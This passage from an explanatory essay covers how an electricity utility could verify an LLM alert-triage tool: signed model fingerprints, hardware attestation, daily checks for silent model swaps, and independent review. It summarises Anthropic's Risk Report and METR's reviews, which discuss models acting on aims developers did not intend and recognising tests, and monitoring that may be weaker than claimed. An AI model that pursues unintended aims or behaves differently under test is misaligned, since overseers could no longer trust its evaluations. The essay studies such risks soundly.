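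The vendor makes a signed record by computing a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and settings, then signing it with a secret key. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. CIP-010 already requires utilities to make a similar check on software they install, to confirm who supplied it and that nobody has altered it.

The vendor of a hosted model could sign one model and run another. *Attestation* addresses this by having the server's hardware sign a statement of what it has loaded. Ahi and colleagues propose using attestation to track models from development to service. The signed record would let an investigator establish which model closed an alert three weeks ago, though it doesn't show that the model is any good.

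Without such a record, the company has to look for changes in behaviour. It could submit the same 50 borderline alerts every day, since models are more likely to disagree about those than about obvious ones. If a new model gave a different verdict on 5% of such alerts, the first day's check would have a 92% chance of showing at least one difference. A model that makes random choices will also vary its verdicts when nothing has changed, so the company has to measure that variation first. By the time a daily check detected the change, the new model could already have closed more than 1,900 alerts.

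The company cannot pass its legal responsibility to the vendor. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the new standards, warns that utilities must be able to demonstrate compliance even for work their vendors do. Auditors may need a vendor's documents overnight, so the contract should guarantee access to them.

### Who checks the case?

Whoever wrote the company's case probably wants to use the tool, so someone else should judge the case. Auditors who check compliance with the CIP standards can confirm that the company authorised its changes and kept its records, but the standards do not require them to decide whether an LLM's verdicts are right. An official who signs an authorisation to operate has to make that kind of judgement, but may lack the means to test the vendor's claims.

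Cybersecurity Dive reports on a 2026 survey of 111 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Respondents said the US government had underinvested in testing and lacked independent evaluation processes, so it could not verify AI companies' claims about their products.

Claims about risk are often too vague to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that others could clearly confirm or refute.

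Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to an assurance case. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, has eight main claims, some with sub-claims, and a list of limitations that serves as a list of defeaters. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the risk assessment, and the section includes that review.

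Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, even if nothing else in the argument changes.

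The review dealt with much larger dangers than a triage tool's mistakes, but the distinction between a correct conclusion and adequate evidence also applies here. A reviewer might agree that the company's tool will not disconnect the control room, because it lacks permission, and still find the figure for missed attacks unreliable. The company could then run the tool with its present permissions, but could not use that figure to justify letting the tool close alerts from the plant.

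The value of a review also depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, but readers would not know about a review that a company had vetoed.

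METR had better terms for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as its internal report, could redact only non-public information, and let METR disclose whether anything had been redacted. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk.

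The electricity company could give its own reviewer similar rights, including access to a sample of closed alerts and to the vendor's failed tests. It could also ask the reviewer to judge separately whether the top claim is probably true and whether the evidence establishes it. If the vendor replaced the model, the reviewer would have to re-examine the sub-claims about bad advice and missed attacks, but not those about the permissions or the one-way link.
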